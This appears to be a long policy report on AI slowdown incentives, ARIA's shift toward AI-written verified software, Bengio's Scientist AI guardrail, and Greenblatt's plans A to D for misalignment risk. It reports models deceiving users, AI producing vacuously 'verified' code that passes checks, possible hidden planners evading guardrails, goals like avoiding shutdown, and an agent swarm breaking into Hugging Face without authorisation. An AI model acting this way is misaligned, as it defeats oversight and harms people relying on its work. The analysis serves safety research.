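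The best recent evidence on how leaders behave comes from September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on one Saturday, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed an essay by Amodei calling for slower development. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. This looks a lot like a stag hunt, with leaders becoming willing to slow down once they see that their rivals are.

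But endorsing an essay is easy, and nobody had yet agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture. Amodei also limited his own offer, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's. Epoch AI puts that lead at about seven months on average, compared with the ten years in Dalrymple's example.

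Amodei's proposal fits the game better in one respect. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. At a perceived risk of 10%, an agreement is stable if players retain more than about 91% of the value, and a mild slowdown might well let them retain that much. But it would remove less of the danger than Dalrymple's safe design, which he assumed would cut accident risk to 0.6%.

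Dalrymple expects the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers to shrink to weeks or days within a few years. If he's right, his assumption of even odds will become more accurate, and neither side will have much of a lead to protect.

### More than two players

*To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of a race for AI supremacy, gave similar results with two actors and with several, so adding players needn't change the basic logic. The length of the race had more effect than the number of actors on which rules helped. In long races, rules that encouraged risk-taking could sometimes make society better off.

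However, trust becomes harder as the number of rivals grows. Suppose that any one rival who races does as much damage as the single rival in Dalrymple's game, and that each is independently 90% likely to wait. With five rivals, the chance that all of them wait is 59%, barely above the 57% that a player needs. With six, it falls to 53%, so the player should race. There are already four large American developers, besides those in China.

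Some rivals won't be part of any agreement. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Followers might slow down if the leaders stopped giving them better models to learn from. But even if the computing needed to train an equally capable model fell only threefold a year, a $140 million training run would cost about $2,400 after ten years. This is an extreme case, because research would probably slow during an agreement, but even a much smaller fall in cost would let in many new developers.

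Suppose an outsider might build mainstream AI while the two original players wait, leaving each with an expected payoff of 0.05, and that either player could beat the outsider by racing. Waiting together for ten years stops being stable once the chance of an outsider doing this exceeds about 24%, or roughly 2.8% a year. To keep the chance below that, the two players would have to maintain controls for the whole decade on everyone with enough chips, including people who never signed the agreement.

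## Why Safeguarded AI changed course and what AI-written proofs can do

Between November 2025 and May 2026, ARIA dropped the parts of Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple had designed to persuade rivals to wait, starting with the machine-learning award. ARIA had planned to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the AI side of the gatekeeper workflow, and had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues he would probably choose none of the teams, because he expected general-purpose models to gain many of the same skills soon anyway. According to ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, the agency's technology chief asked why they didn't stop the process right away, and they did so within two conversations. ARIA moved the money to the programme's toolkit, which consists of the formal languages, databases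 and review software that people and AI agents would use to build proofs.

ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks and clinical trials, though teams from the first round could finish. It wrote that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI (AI that can do serious harm as well as good) might stay out of open circulation. The demonstrations were supposed to show a much safer way to provide powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but a gatekeeper restrains only those who choose to use it if people can get the dangerous abilities elsewhere.

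In April 2026, after almost three years in charge, Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann and became its technical advisor. Programme directors typically serve three years, as ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains, so the change isn't strong evidence that he had lost faith in the programme. In her revised thesis that May, Ammann wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would work on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. It would start with cybersecurity and finish at the end of 2027.

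The new plan has a £20 million budget for security software with machine-checked proofs. According to ARIA's call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify something for six weeks, an independent red team (experts who try to break in) attacks it for one week, and the teams spend the last week reviewing the results and picking a harder target. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones.

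### What Dalrymple now expects

In January 2026 Dalrymple told the Guardian that the world might not have time to get ahead of the risks from advanced AI. He thought economic pressure would bring the systems into use before anyone had the science to show they were reliable, so the next best option was to control and limit the damage. That month he also cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

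These statements are more consistent than they seem, because Dalrymple had become more confident in the models but less confident that anyone could control who has them. In the written interview *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, Vals asked him to explain both changes. He said that language models learn from nearly all human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals, and that this teaches them enough about what is good for further training to build on. But the method for training reasoning models is already public, and he considers it very close to producing dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Because of this and China's progress in chipmaking, he no longer thinks proliferation is avoidable.

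Dalrymple concludes that a pause would have been better in 2023 and that now is an exceptionally dangerous time for one. He wants aligned superintelligence as soon as possible so that it can prepare the world for AI attacks, for instance by rewriting all critical software with proofs. In the waiting game, people gained time by delaying F, the arrival of dangerous AI. Dalrymple now wants to let frontier AI development continue and use it to reach R, the arrival of the safe system, as soon as possible.

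That would be a bad trade if he's wrong about alignment. In *Dialogue*, an exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he accepts that models in 2026 still often try to deceive their users. He also says that he regained his confidence partly by talking to models about what goodness is, and that this should make some readers very suspicious. Their suspicion would be reasonable, because a conversation can't show how a model will behave once people can't check its work. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

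AI-written proofs would be useful even if Dalrymple is too optimistic. A small program can check a proof whether or not its author is trustworthy, so even an unreliable model can produce reliable software. ARIA's bet on the toolkit therefore depends less on alignment than his wider view does.

Safeguarded AI could still speed up frontier AI development. ARIA plans to release its tools openly, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will train their next models on them, partly because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. A model that gets better at proofs this way may also get better at reasoning in general.

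### What proofs cost before AI

The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. In 2009, a research group in Sydney finished proving that the seL4 code meets its specification. Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified* describes how the group later extended the proof to the compiled program and to security properties.

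ARIA estimates that verifying 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. By either estimate, one person verified about two lines of code per working day. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would take more than 20,000 person-years, and probably more because proof effort has tended to grow faster than the size of the software.

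Formal verification has worked well when somebody paid for it. From 2012 to 2017 the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, which built formally verified control software for real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Expert red teams could not break it. (Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.) HACMS is the best evidence that verified software can withstand skilled human attackers, but it doesn't show that the software would withstand AI attackers, which might find weaknesses in whatever the proofs didn't cover.

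AI has made proofs much easier to find. It has helped less with specifications, and there is little sign so far that it has made the physical world easier to model.

### Finding proofs

In 2025, proofs were still the weakest part of AI-written verified software. On VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks in the proof language Lean, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code 72.6% of the time and correct specifications 52.3% of the time, but completed the proof only 4.9% of the time, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

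Later that year, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tested models on 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, the model had to write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for checking programs written in Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, while Lean leaves more of them to the writer. Success on the easier task of verification alone in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

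These were mostly small, self-contained tasks. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on 43 whole repositories, collections of files that have to work together. The repositories had about 63 specifications each on average, and the agents had 90 minutes to write both the code and the proofs in Lean. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with eight, and was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

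GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications. If its failures had been scattered at random, the chance of completing an average repository would have been:

0.873^63 ≈ 0.0002

Ye and colleagues found that the failures were concentrated in a few hard repositories. Nine of the 16 repositories that GPT-5.5 left unfinished had more than ten unproved specifications, usually because the agent had missed some general fact that many of the proofs needed. This is bad news for critical infrastructure, which probably has more in common with the hard repositories than the easy ones. But both models are now out of date, and 90 minutes is a short time for this kind of work.

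*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) shows what agents can do with more time. The two MIT researchers used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, against a detailed model of the processor that includes interrupts, shared memory and power failures. The work took 102 days. The agents ran for 2,153 hours and received 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Most prompts told an agent which proof to finish. In the long ones, the researchers decided which abstraction to use, and sometimes overruled a bad one that an agent had proposed.

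If both researchers worked on it every day, they spent 204 person-days, or about 0.56 person-years. The seL4 proof took 36 to 48 times as much work. The comparison favors AI, because the seL4 team had to invent many of its methods and was verifying a system for use in real products. Even so, a difference this large is hard to explain without a big contribution from the agents.

Translation may take even less human effort. The company Theorem reports in *lf-lean* that AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another, with about two person-days of human work instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years. People had to define a correct translation only once, and a program could then check every case. The 350-fold saving relies on the company's own estimate of the manual work, and textbook exercises are an easy test.

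In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. Agents that can do this can probably write most of the proofs that ordinary software needs. But mathematicians had already stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely, while nobody has precisely specified what the software in a water treatment plant must do.

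Some results are much weaker. Much of the software in critical infrastructure is old C code. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models on 303 C functions, and only 31.4% of their outputs passed verification. The models included Gemini 2.5, so newer ones would probably do better, but it's hard to say how much because the field changes benchmarks so often. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), no benchmark for Lean or Verus has yet become standard.

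### Saying what the software should do

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library that nearly every computer uses, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that returned the file unchanged, without compressing it, would meet the same specification. The team didn't write such a program, but an AI under pressure to produce verified code might, and the proof checker would accept it.

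Something similar happens in practice. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system for writing verified programs, and ran it on 164 short programming tasks, ten times each. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, only 1.9% came with a proof that referred to anything in the separate specification, and almost 95% came with no guarantee about the program's result. The checker had confirmed more basic facts, such as that the program eventually stops.

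Claude may have been capable of more, since the original system's instructions didn't require a promise about the result. The finding is therefore mainly a warning about how researchers count "verified" programs. It still matters because a government that paid for verified software by the line could easily get the 1.9% kind of success and mistake it for the 99% kind.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested a stricter system of their own, which accepts a program only if its proof refers to the specification. Between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. To show how this can happen, the paper gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program can return 0 and still be verified.

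AI can help people find such mistakes. While building their benchmark, Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. A machine can find a contradiction by itself, but recognizing that a consistent specification describes the wrong behavior requires somebody who knows what the users wanted.

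Engineers can partly avoid this problem when they are replacing an old program without changing what it does, because the old program serves as the specification, much as in Theorem's translation. The new version would reproduce the old one's mistakes, so engineers would have to add rules against the dangerous ones, such as reading parts of memory that the program shouldn't touch. Hackers often exploit these mistakes. The rules against them are similar for almost every program, so this part of the work could probably go quickly. Specifying what a hospital's record system should let each member of staff see would take much longer.

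ARIA considers the remaining risk serious enough to pay for a red team. In its call for proposals, it warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of expected attacks may omit real ones, and that the proof may rest on assumptions that fail once the software is in use.

### Modelling the physical world

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of plans to use formal verification for AI safety. He argued that proofs are about symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argued, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about an AI acting in the real world. He didn't expect advanced AI to fix this in time (in this report's terms, he expected F to come before R), because an AI capable of building the necessary models would itself be dangerous.

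Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have some good answers. They only promise a bound that depends on the model, and engineers already build bridges and aircraft with approximate models and safety margins. Ammann also keeps Dalrymple's backup controller and continued checks on the model. This seems good enough for a power grid, because people designed the grid and its equations are well known.

Dickson's argument is much stronger for biology. A DNA synthesizer could be proven never to make anything on a list of known pathogens. But proving that an unlisted sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does inside a human body, and wider safety margins don't help much when nobody knows which effects to look for. Modeling how people respond to persuasion would be at least as hard. So his critique rules out much of what the Open Agency Architecture needed, but not verified grids and locks.

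ARIA has moved towards problems where the critique has less force. Its call defines "pure cyber" as attacks that work only by sending bits through wires to code running on hardware. The range of such attacks is limited, and people can in principle describe them all. The definition excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers, and physical side channels, where an attacker learns secrets from, for example, a chip's power use.

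Even purely cyber systems run on physical chips. Manufacturers usually describe how a processor should behave in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and two chips may implement the same ambiguous sentence differently. Attackers can target any layer below the one a proof covers. Kaashoek and Zeldovich extended their proof down to a formal model of the processor, which removes several of those layers, but a real chip can still differ from its model.

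Nearly all the impressive results of 2025 and 2026 come from software and mathematics. The teams in ARIA's first round on physical systems may add some evidence from other fields. One team, working on drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. Interviews don't get much faster when proofs become easier to produce. By cancelling the second round, ARIA also gave up its best opportunity to find out how much AI can speed up the work other than writing proofs.

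### Whether verified infrastructure would end the danger

ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even if AI rewrote and verified all the important software in the world, and every specification was right, the other 60–70% would remain. An AI that couldn't break into a system might instead persuade an employee to let it in. ARIA is right that verified software would let defenders concentrate on these other routes, but some of them are harder to close than the one verification removes.

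A system built from verified parts isn't necessarily safe either. In a keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. For example, two verified programs can each be designed on the assumption that the other checks a password, so neither checks it.

Most importantly, secure infrastructure doesn't stop anybody from building dangerous AI. It would do little against an engineered pathogen or a government that uses AI to seize power, so the acute risk period would continue even after a complete rewrite of the world's software. Verified infrastructure alone therefore reduces the damage from one class of attacks but doesn't achieve stabilization. Ammann writes about resilience and doesn't claim otherwise, and Dalrymple now hopes that aligned superintelligence will end the acute risk period.

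But some of ARIA's targets could contribute to stabilization more directly. It wants to verify the software that runs AI models and to build provable barriers around AI agents. If these barriers stopped thieves from stealing a leading company's models, dangerous capabilities would take longer to spread, and S would grow. They might also let developers use powerful AI for safety research with less risk that it escapes. An agreement between governments would be easier to enforce if inspectors could trust the software that monitors data centres. Carlsmith expects safety to come from many such improvements, and in his view verified software could be an important one. Verified software would not be enough by itself, though, because stabilization would still depend on the agreement, the research or the extra time that it helps to provide.

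### How long replacement would take

Finding a proof used to take so long that hardly anyone worried about whether the verified code would be adopted. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three reasons why verification is rare: the tools are missing, using them is expensive, and people may not adopt verified code even when it exists. AI is reducing the first two problems. Adoption is part of D, the time a safe system needs to take effect, and seL4 gives some idea of how long it can take. Companies use seL4 in security- and safety-critical products, but 17 years after the proof, Heiser (2026), one of its creators, was still writing about the practical challenges of using it.

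Operators are slow to install even ordinary fixes. Ammann points out that they have to wait for scheduled maintenance, keep old equipment working and avoid interruptions, so known flaws stay unfixed in the meantime. A verified replacement is a bigger change than a patch, and the operator of a power station has good reason to test it for months before trusting it.

ARIA has two ways to shorten this. It can verify software that many systems share, such as a browser or the code on Android phones, so that one update protects a very large number of people. It can also put something new in front of the old equipment. Dalrymple's favourite example was a verified firewall for connections, such as those between a control room and a substation, that once ran over dedicated wires and now run over the internet. The old equipment keeps its flaws, but it is much harder for attackers to reach from outside.

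The following estimates are rough guesses, and they assume that good verified software exists when the current projects end, in late November 2027.

| What has to change | Time to replace most of it | Protection in place |
|---|---|---|
| Phones, browsers and other software that updates itself | 6 to 12 months | Mid to late 2028 |
| Firewalls in front of old equipment | 2 to 4 years | Late 2029 to late 2031 |
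| Industrial equipment, replaced when it wears out | 10 to 15 years | Late 2037 to late 2042 |

If AI that automates research arrives in mid-2028 and similar abilities spread within three to seven months, only the first row would be ready in time, and barely. The second could be ready if F came in the 2030s, or if people delayed it by two or three years. The third is too late under any forecast in this report. More capable AI could get the software ready sooner, but it would speed up the remaining work less, because technicians still have to visit the substations.

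The starting date is also optimistic. ARIA's teams are verifying individual components, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. Those people would need other funding, and operators would need a reason to buy what they build. Governments could speed this up by requiring verified firewalls for water and electricity systems, as they already require other safety equipment.

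Unlike a plan to stop a takeover, though, this one doesn't have to be finished to be useful. Every water plant behind a verified firewall is harder to attack, even if others haven't been upgraded. And attackers won't wait for AI that automates research. According to ARIA's call, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave only to selected defenders, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The dangerous capability needed for attacks of this kind already exists, so the replacement work, which hasn't started, is already late.

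Ammann compares the task to the year 2000 problem, when programmers around the world fixed software that stored years as two digits, and the predicted disaster never came. She adds that this time nobody knows the deadline. Operators who wait for proof that AI attacks are a serious threat will probably not get it until an attack happens.

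## Bengio's Scientist AI

Hackers could still get past ARIA's verified software by persuading an employee to let them in, and nobody knows how to write a formal specification that rules out persuasion. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who shared the 2018 Turing Award, hopes to cover cases like this with estimates instead of proofs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true and would have no goals of its own. People who run other AI systems could ask it how likely a planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

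Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger comes from agency, which they divide into intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Companies first train models to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, and then reward them for results that people like. In the group's view, either step can leave a model with goals nobody chose, such as avoiding shutdown. A Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only answer questions with probabilities.

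### Theories and answers

The system has two parts. The first generates theories that might explain the data, written as statements about causes and effects, and weights each one:

weight ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data, given the theory)

This is Bayes' rule with a prior that favors simpler theories. A theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, so the data must be 1,024 times more probable under the longer theory for the two to end up equal.

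The second part answers questions. Ideally, it would compute a weighted average of every theory's predictions. There are far too many theories for that, so developers would train a neural network to approximate the average. The theory generator can supply invented examples for training. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on one page of code but can produce unlimited practice games.

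The data also need preparation, because a model trained to continue text learns what people would write, including their mistakes and lies. A Scientist AI's developers would instead record most text as the fact that someone made a particular claim on a particular date. The claim's truth is then one possible explanation of why the person made it, and a wish to deceive is another. Developers would reserve the plain statement "X is true" for things like direct measurements and proven theorems, and for hypotheses whose probability they want to know.

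Even a system like this could influence events. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers who read the prediction may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A prediction that the bank will survive might also be self-fulfilling, so the system could steer events by choosing which of two correct answers to give. One remedy is to ask for the probability in an imagined world where nobody reads the answer. That prevents the steering, but a bank regulator wants the probability in the real world, where people may read the answer and act on it. In the 2026 version of the design, ordinary code outside the model picks between the self-fulfilling answers, using rules that people can inspect.

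### Why more computing power should make it safer

With current training methods, more computing power can make a model more dangerous. Companies reward a model for scoring well on a measure of what they want, and a stronger model may find ways to score well that they didn't want, including deceiving the people scoring it.

A Scientist AI's training would have only one best outcome. Once developers fix the data and the preference for simple theories, each properly posed question has one correct probability, even if nobody can calculate it exactly. More computing power should bring the network's answers closer to that probability, and a system that always gave it could not bias its answers towards a goal.

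This is a good argument about honesty, but an honest answer can still be badly wrong, because the correct probability depends on what the data contain. The system might also never find the right theory. Bengio and colleagues would make sure it considers every theory human scientists have already proposed, but this helps least with new kinds of danger. As of 2025, researchers had tried these training methods only on narrow scientific problems, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

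Nobody will have unlimited computing power, so a real predictor will always make some errors, and in principle those errors could add up to a hidden plan. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to limit the chance of this. They consider harms that a predictor could cause only by underestimating danger many times in a coordinated way, or by an enormous amount. Under stated assumptions, they prove that at any point in training:

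P(dangerous predictor) ≤ (largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error) × (the most that training can multiply that share)

If one in a million predictors at every level of error were dangerous, and training could multiply that share by at most 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues expect the multiplier to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers.

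A sceptic might worry more about the multiplier than Bengio and colleagues do, because a good predictor has to model liars and schemers accurately, and a network that can work out a scheme has much of what it needs to carry one out. Bengio and colleagues accept that a hidden planner could arise inside the network. They argue that it would either have to show up in the system's written explanations or keep making errors that training penalises. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about how neural networks learn, and only experiments can settle it.

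### The guardrail rule

This guardrail needs only an estimate of risk before it lets an AI act, whereas a gatekeeper in Safeguarded AI needs a proof. In the 2025 proposal, the Scientist AI lists the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action breaks at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold. The 2026 version compares the risk with what would happen if the system did nothing.

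Suppose an AI agent that runs a hospital's computers is about to install a software package to fix a billing fault. The designers have marked the loss of patient records as a harm. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory about the package | Weight | Chance of losing records if installed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 98% | 0.1% |
| Hackers have tampered with it | 2% | 60% |

The averaged risk is:

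0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 60% ≈ 1.3%

If the agent installs nothing, there is still a 0.1% chance that the hospital loses the records. The guardrail compares the two risks as log-odds:

ln(0.013/0.987) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ 2.6

The hospital has set its threshold at 0.7, which lets an action roughly double the odds of harm, so the guardrail blocks the installation. A system that used only the most likely theory would have allowed it. The guardrail also compares the action with doing nothing. If hackers were already exploiting a flaw that the package fixes, and not installing it carried a 5% risk of harm, the difference would be −1.4 and the guardrail would allow the installation.

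Using Dalrymple's credal sets would mean judging the package by its worst case, 60%, however unlikely the tampering was. Averaging makes paralysis less likely, but the decision then depends on estimating small probabilities accurately. In this example, the guardrail allows the package if it estimates the chance of tampering at below about one in 600. If the true figure is 2% and the guardrail estimates 0.1%, the agent installs the package. Testers could check this kind of judgment by planting thousands of tampered packages, but they can't do the same for catastrophes that have never happened.

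Small risks can also accumulate. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each adding an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing one, even though every action passes the guardrail's check. The guardrail therefore has to assess the agent's whole plan and its history. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, intends it to do this. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so each question would have to include the history.

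### What LawZero has done so far

Bengio launched LawZero as a nonprofit in Montreal in June 2025. It began with about US$30 million from donors, and a Gates Foundation grant that August brought the total to more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026. Canada and Germany announced joint funding in September 2026. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts the funding at C$300 million (US$216 million), while LawZero (2026) describes it as "up to" that amount. The Gentle Light, summarizing Globe and Mail coverage, reported that LawZero had roughly 30 staff before the deal and needed most of the money for computing power and researchers.

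The main technical result is the 2026 safety case. It sets out what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. This is a large gap, because the argument depends on separating the two correctly across an enormous amount of text. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions but hasn't published a test of a complete Scientist AI.

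Neither Bengio nor LawZero has given a date for a working guardrail or for a frontier-scale Scientist AI. The 2025 proposal calls for researchers to pursue two plans in parallel so that they have something to offer whenever the danger arrives. The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to explain and estimate risks, and the long-term plan is to train a Scientist AI from scratch. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models, and one of its executives said that a totally new model would come "maybe at the end", according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

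The fine-tuned version is therefore the most likely to be ready by 2027 to 2029, when most forecasters expect AI that automates research. But a fine-tuned model has already learned to imitate people, which Bengio wants to avoid. The theoretical guarantees apply only to the version trained from scratch. An early guardrail might still be much better than nothing, but its developers would have to show this through ordinary testing, which has limits.

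### Developers who don't install it

A guardrail protects people only from the AI systems it is attached to. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. A good guardrail might have prevented this, because OpenAI ran the agents and could have had every action checked. But a guardrail would not protect people from the systems of a developer who doesn't want one, or from an open-weight model, because users can run the model without the guardrail.

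If a Scientist AI guardrail is as large as the agent and checks every action, it could roughly double a company's computing bill, and add more if it reasons at length before each decision. A company that skips the check can sell a cheaper and faster agent, so careful companies would probably want a law requiring every company to use a guardrail.

A guardrail could help make the first builder safe, but at the current lag between the first builder and those who follow, that gains only three to seven months. After that, something else would have to protect the world from people who never installed a guardrail.

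### Whether prediction is strong enough

A system that only answers questions may not do enough. Companies want agents that finish work, and a defender facing an attack at machine speed needs a system that can act. Bengio and colleagues address this well for science. A Scientist AI could work out which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, and people could then carry it out. This is slower than letting an agent run the laboratory, but most of the intellectual work doesn't need an agent. For everything else, companies could keep using agents with a guardrail attached.

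Bengio and colleagues have a weaker answer for defence against a rogue superintelligence. They write that humanity may need a safe agentic superintelligence for this, since treaties can't remove the threat entirely. They would use the Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build such a system safely, and how. A Scientist AI would have no reason to hide flaws in the design, as an untrustworthy agent might.

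If they're right, Scientist AI is only part of a stabilization system. It could make research on the defender itself much safer, but people would then have to build and deploy the defender, which would therefore be ready later than Scientist AI. Nobody has given a date for either.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user can easily turn a good predictor into an agent by asking which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, carrying it out, adding the result to the next question and asking again. A short program could automate this. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mainly propose having another copy of the system check each question and answer.

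LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to a harm on the designers' list, so the user gets no answer.

The check works only while LawZero controls the system, because it is separate from the predictor and anyone who steals or downloads the predictor can remove it. LawZero would therefore have to protect a powerful Scientist AI about as carefully as a frontier company protects its best model, and it couldn't safely publish the parameters. More computing power may make hidden goals less likely, but it also makes the predictor more useful to a thief. The 2026 safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is no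 longer only trying to prevent such agents. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as part of its current research.

### Keeping up with the frontier

Training at the frontier may cost more than a nonprofit can afford. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the full Canadian and German commitment would pay for one and a half runs, with nothing left for other expenses. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less compute than that, which makes the budget less of an obstacle. But companies also spend heavily on experiments, and they are improving a method they know works. LawZero would be trying a new method at this scale for the first time, so it should expect more failures.

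Bengio and colleagues think their approach needs less real-world data, because describing how the world works takes far less information than learning every answer separately. This could reduce the cost of collecting data, but not necessarily of computing. The better reply is that LawZero can make a guardrail by adapting someone else's frontier model instead of training its own.

Bengio's proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get around it. But the best model that LawZero can freely download is about three months behind the frontier, so its time horizon is probably little more than half the leader's. The guardrail could make up some of the difference by spending longer on each decision, and it may be easier to recognise a dangerous plan than to invent one. Nobody knows whether this would be enough against an agent trying to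 hide its plan.

LawZero would be in a much stronger position if frontier companies let it build guardrails from their best models. It hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer that isn't at the frontier. A partnership with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would help more than another few hundred million dollars, but LawZero would then depend on the companies whose systems it wants to check.

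### What Bengio wants in the meantime

Bengio doesn't expect technology alone to solve the problem. The 2025 proposal also calls for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. Bengio hopes countries will agree to strict rules more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits safely. Dalrymple makes a similar argument for why rivals might wait.

In September 2026 Bengio told the news agency AFP that the world needs controls similar to those on nuclear arms, with "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". He wants all companies, particularly American ones, to comply. He said society needs time to put the rules in place, but didn't say how much. If the delay has to last until a Scientist AI trained from scratch is ready, nobody can say how long it would be.

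Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes" that same week, according to The Korea Times, while Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she would invite the largest AI companies to discuss how to pace frontier development. Most leading AI companies are American, so a treaty without the United States would leave out the developers Bengio most wants to restrain.

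In an open letter in October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio urged safety-minded staff at those companies to quit. Some of them might join LawZero, which needs researchers. But they are also the employees most likely to persuade a frontier company to install a guardrail, or to notice if it turned one off.

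## AI 2040 and how much time each plan assumes

Bengio's system would help with research by answering questions. In another group of plans, the stabilization AI is a trusted AI that does the research itself. People slow down, make AI of roughly human ability trustworthy, and then let it work out how to make its more capable successors safe. The plans assume very different amounts of time for this, from ten years to almost none.

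In July 2023, OpenAI set itself a deadline for something similar. It created the Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. The four years would have ended in July 2027, the same year in which the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher.

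### Four amounts of time

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted the possibilities by how much political will there is, and therefore how much time:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of slow, controlled progress.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years.
- **Plan C:** the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands over to AI quickly and perhaps clumsily.
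- **Plan D:** the company as a whole won't slow down, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.

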